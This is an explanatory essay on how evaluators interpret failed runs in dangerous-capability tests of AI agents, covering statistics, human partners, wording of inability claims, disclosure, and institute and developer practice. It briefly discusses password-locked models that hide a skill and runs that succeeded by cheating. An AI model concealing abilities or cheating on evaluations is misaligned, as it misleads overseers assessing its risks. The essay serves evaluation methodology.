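An evaluator may need to draw opposite conclusions about two agents with the same score. In an invented evaluation, two agents each get 20 runs at a task with ten stages that must be completed in order. Agent A has an 80% chance of completing each stage. Agent B has a 95% chance at nine of the stages but only a 2% chance at stage 7, which needs specialist judgement that B lacks.

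### Two agents that score zero

If the stages are independent, A has a 10.7% chance of finishing a run (0.8^10) and B has a 1.3% chance (0.95^9 × 0.02). The chance of finishing none of 20 runs is 10% for A and 78% for B. In this example, both finish none, so each scores 0 out of 20.

A string of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is s, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives

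s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, s is 13.9%. An agent with a higher success rate would fail all 20 runs less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 15%. The true rates of both agents are under that limit. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

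The limit applies only to the model, scaffold and budget in the test, and only if the runs are independent. If all 20 failures share one cause, they may provide little more evidence than a single failure, which rules out only success rates above 95%.

### Adding a partner

Each agent now gets a partner who knows nothing about the subject. The partner recognises a failed stage, restores the state from just before it, and lets the agent try again, up to three tries per stage. A then passes each stage 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and finishes 92% of its runs, with the partner stepping in only two or three times per run. B passes stage 7 only 5.9% of the time (1 − 0.98³), so it finishes about 6% of its runs.

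| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a stage | 80% at all ten | 95% at nine, 2% at stage 7 |
| Runs finished alone | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| Chance of 0 out of 20 | 10% | 78% |
| Runs finished with the partner | 92% | 6% |

A's advantage with the partner doesn't depend on its higher solo success rate. An agent with a 65% chance of passing each stage would finish 1.3% of its runs alone, the same as B, but 65% with this partner.

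An expert partner could also change the result for B. If the expert supplied what B lacks and this raised its chance of passing stage 7 to 80% per try, B would finish 99% of its runs with three tries per stage. B's weakness therefore provides almost no safety margin against specialists, although it does provide one against novices.

### Telling the agents apart

The first clue is in the logs, where A's failures are spread across the stages and B's cluster at stage 7. About 14 of B's 20 runs should stop there, compared with about one of A's. Average progress would mislead the evaluator, because B completes 5.0 stages on average in its failed runs and A only 2.8. B therefore looks stronger, even though A is far more useful to a novice.

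Only about three of A's 20 runs reach stage 9, so the logs give little evidence about its later stages. If A had a stage like B's stage 7 near the end, its logs would look much the same. Ten clean restarts at each stage can check this. A should pass about eight of the ten at each stage, and would fail all ten at a given stage about once in ten million times, while B has an 82% chance of failing all ten at stage 7.

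Ten restarts are enough to tell A from B but not to show that a novice partner can't help B. After ten failures, B's success rate at stage 7 could still be as high as 26%. At that rate B would pass the stage within three tries 59% of the time, so the partner could get it through more than half of its runs. In 60 restarts B would most likely pass once. That result would put its success rate below about 8% and its chance of passing within three tries below about 21%.

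The logs and restarts don't show why B fails at stage 7. Once the evaluator has ruled out a faulty task and a refusal, the paired knowledge questions and a rerun that supplies the missing fact can show whether B lacks knowledge. The evaluator can then use counted help to test the prediction about partners. If a helper sends A only reports of failure, A should finish most of its runs, and B should still stall at stage 7.

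### When retries fail or the partner misses errors

The 92% for A assumes that each try is independent and that the partner always recognises a failure. Both assumptions are generous. An agent that has misread a stage may misread it the same way every time, in which case retrying doesn't help. If the partner misses a failure, the agent carries the error forward and the run fails.

| Assumption | Runs A finishes with the partner |
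|---|---|
| Every try is independent and the partner sees every failure | 92% |
| A quarter of failures would recur on every try | 58% |
| Half of failures would recur on every try | 34% |
| All failures would recur on every try | 11% |
| The partner notices nine failures in ten | 74% |
| The partner notices half of them | 30% |
| The partner notices none | 11% |

When a quarter of failures recur, A's chance of getting through a stage in three tries falls only from 99.2% to 94.6%. Over ten stages, that lowers the share of runs it finishes from 92% to 58%.

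Both assumptions can be tested. To measure recurrence, the evaluator restores several failed stages and retries each one many times. If some stages almost never succeed on a retry and others nearly always do, the tries are not independent. To measure recognition, the evaluator shows people with the right level of skill a mixture of failed and completed stages and asks them which ones failed. Novices would probably be better at telling them apart in hacking competitions than in laboratory work.

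A third assumption is that the evaluator can restore the state. That often fails with a live target, so the evaluator should also report what A achieves in a single try.

### What the evaluator may write

Each check permits a somewhat stronger sentence. The examples below are for agent B, and each row assumes the checks above it.

| Evidence | What the evaluator may write | What still lacks support |
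|---|---|---|
| Failed runs only | "The agent finished 0 of 20 runs with this model, scaffold and budget. Its success rate in this setup is below 14% (95% confidence)." | That the model cannot do the task, or lacks knowledge |
| Checked logs | "We found no faults in the test that explain the failures. Fourteen of the 20 runs stopped at stage 7." | That the agent could do the later stages, or why it stopped |
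| Clean restarts | "From correct starting states, the agent usually passed nine stages but passed stage 7 once in 60 tries." | That the cause is missing knowledge, or that no partner could help |
| Counted help | "The agent finished 1 of 20 runs when helpers added no subject information, and 18 of 20 when they did." | How much better real users do with the model than without it |

If the logs do reveal faults, the evaluator has to recalculate the limit. For example, if five of the 20 runs were refusals, only 15 tested the agent's ability, and the limit rises from 14% to 18%.

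The choice of verb matters most. "Did not" is always safe, because it describes the runs. "Could not, in the setups we tried" requires working tools, runs in which the agent engaged with the task, and a serious effort to improve the scaffold. "Cannot" also requires a margin for improvements that others may find later. Explaining the failure with "because" requires an experiment, such as a rerun with one step changed.

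The claim that a model "gives novices no significant uplift" requires a trial that compares people with and without the model. Counting the help an agent received shows what a particular kind of message did for the agent, but not how many novices would have thought to send that message or would have finished the task with a search engine. Without a trial, the evaluator can write that the agent needed specialist help at one stage, and name the stage.

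Different claims based on the logs also need different standards of proof. Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding what an analysis is for before starting, because a few confirmed incidents can be enough to show that a danger exists, whereas a claim about causes needs low rates of both missed cases and false alarms. For an inability argument, the worst mistake is to count a slip that anyone could fix as missing knowledge, so the evaluator should check the missing-knowledge labels most carefully.

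### When the right finding is "cannot tell"

Sometimes the evidence supports neither conclusion. This happens when the runs never reached the stage the claim is about, when the model refused at that stage, when labellers disagree about enough failures to change the result, or when the upper limit is above the level that would cause concern. For example, a developer's argument might require that a novice and agent B finish fewer than 10% of runs. Neither ten failed restarts at stage 7 nor one pass in 60 can establish this, even though the true figure is 6%.

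An evaluator who reports "cannot tell" should also state the next test that would settle the question and what will be done until then. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on strong performance in preliminary tests, while benchmarking continued. OpenAI did not claim that the model had reached the level, but it also did not treat unfinished testing as reassurance. An evaluator with 0 out of 20 and a high limit is in a similar position and can use the same words.

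A developer who writes "cannot tell" about every failed task will apply safeguards to harmless models, and readers will start to ignore the finding. Developers can avoid this by running the easiest tests first. In the example, ten restarts at one stage were enough to rule out A's pattern of scattered slips.

### What to disclose

Readers can check a conclusion only if they know what the evaluator did. A report on failed runs should give:

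- the model version, whether its safeguards were on, the scaffold and the tools
- the number of tasks and runs, including runs that crashed or that the evaluator discarded
- the limits on tokens, turns and time, and whether scores were still rising at those limits
- every human input, with its content and the skill of the person who gave it
- the results at each milestone and restart, with the briefing that the agent received
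- the faults found in the test, with scores that include and exclude the affected runs
- how the evaluator sorted the failures, and how often labellers agreed
- the threat and kind of user that the conclusion covers, and the score that would have reversed it

In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why. A third party can then check those explanations against the logs. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough. Later measurements of the agent can test whether that margin was large enough.

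Evaluators can bias a score by choosing which runs to discard or repeat. METR's rule is that they should not use this discretion to lower the total, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. The rule makes sense for failed tasks, since removing a broken run should normally raise the agent's score. A lower score is legitimate when the removed runs were successes that depended on cheating, and the report should list those runs separately.

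METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model whose abilities the evaluators already know. One option is a password-locked model, which developers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure fails to find that skill, it can miss hidden abilities, and the evaluators should say so when they report an inability in a new model.

Full logs of harmful tasks may contain dangerous details, so evaluators often can't publish them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive material and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

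### How institutes and developers word their findings

UK AISI's recent reports mostly stay within the first two rows of the wording table. On its Zero Energy range, AISI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "did not solve it in any attempt", which describes the runs without claiming that the model can't solve it. If Sol had made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, failing all of them would put its success rate in that setup below about 22%. When Claude Mythos Preview failed the industrial range, AISI used the logs to identify where the model got stuck and declined to draw a conclusion about industrial attacks.

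AISI is right to treat successes differently, because one success proves an ability while a failure does not disprove it. It called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI also presented the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities. Help Net Security reports that AISI said better scaffolds, larger budgets and a person steering the agent could improve the results. It also reports that AISI had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker, so AISI makes no claim about this even where Sol failed.

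The run counts are also a good model for disclosure. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Readers can score GPT-6 Astra as 11 of 11 or 11 of 12 and see that the conclusion doesn't change.

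A score of zero can be hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of cyber skills, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in its hardest tier, Elite. It also reports that Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard. Under METR's guidelines, success should fall as tasks get harder, and a low rate on easy tasks is a possible sign of weak elicitation. Sol's flat scores may only mean that the tiers don't match what agents find difficult. But until someone explains them, Sol's zero on Elite is weaker evidence of inability than it would be if its scores had started high and declined steadily.

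Developers have to go further than institutes, because their safety policies require them to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says that the model's "failure modes limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise".

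The second sentence draws a conclusion about people from the ways a model fails, which agents A and B show to be risky. The inference is sound if the failures are like B's, in judgement that only an expert could supply, but not if they are like A's. It also covers only substitution, so it doesn't rule out the model giving substantial help to a team that already includes an expert. Both cards treat their models as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, which the Mythos 5.1 card describes as meaningful help for someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon.

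Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 separates the two kinds of failure more explicitly. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The teams reported significant operational problems, which the card attributes to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's capability. The card separately describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. The operational problems resemble agent A's slips, and a better product could remove them, while the failures of judgment resemble agent B's missing stage.

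The same exercise suggests that a model can help people substantially while remaining below a threshold. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. These are opinions about what people would have managed, and a comparison group working without the model would be much better evidence.

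Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have changed it. The same objection applies to most published findings about failed tasks. If Anthropic had stated in advance that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would cross the threshold, readers could judge how far short a score of 3 falls and how much of that gap a better tool or a more skilled partner might close.
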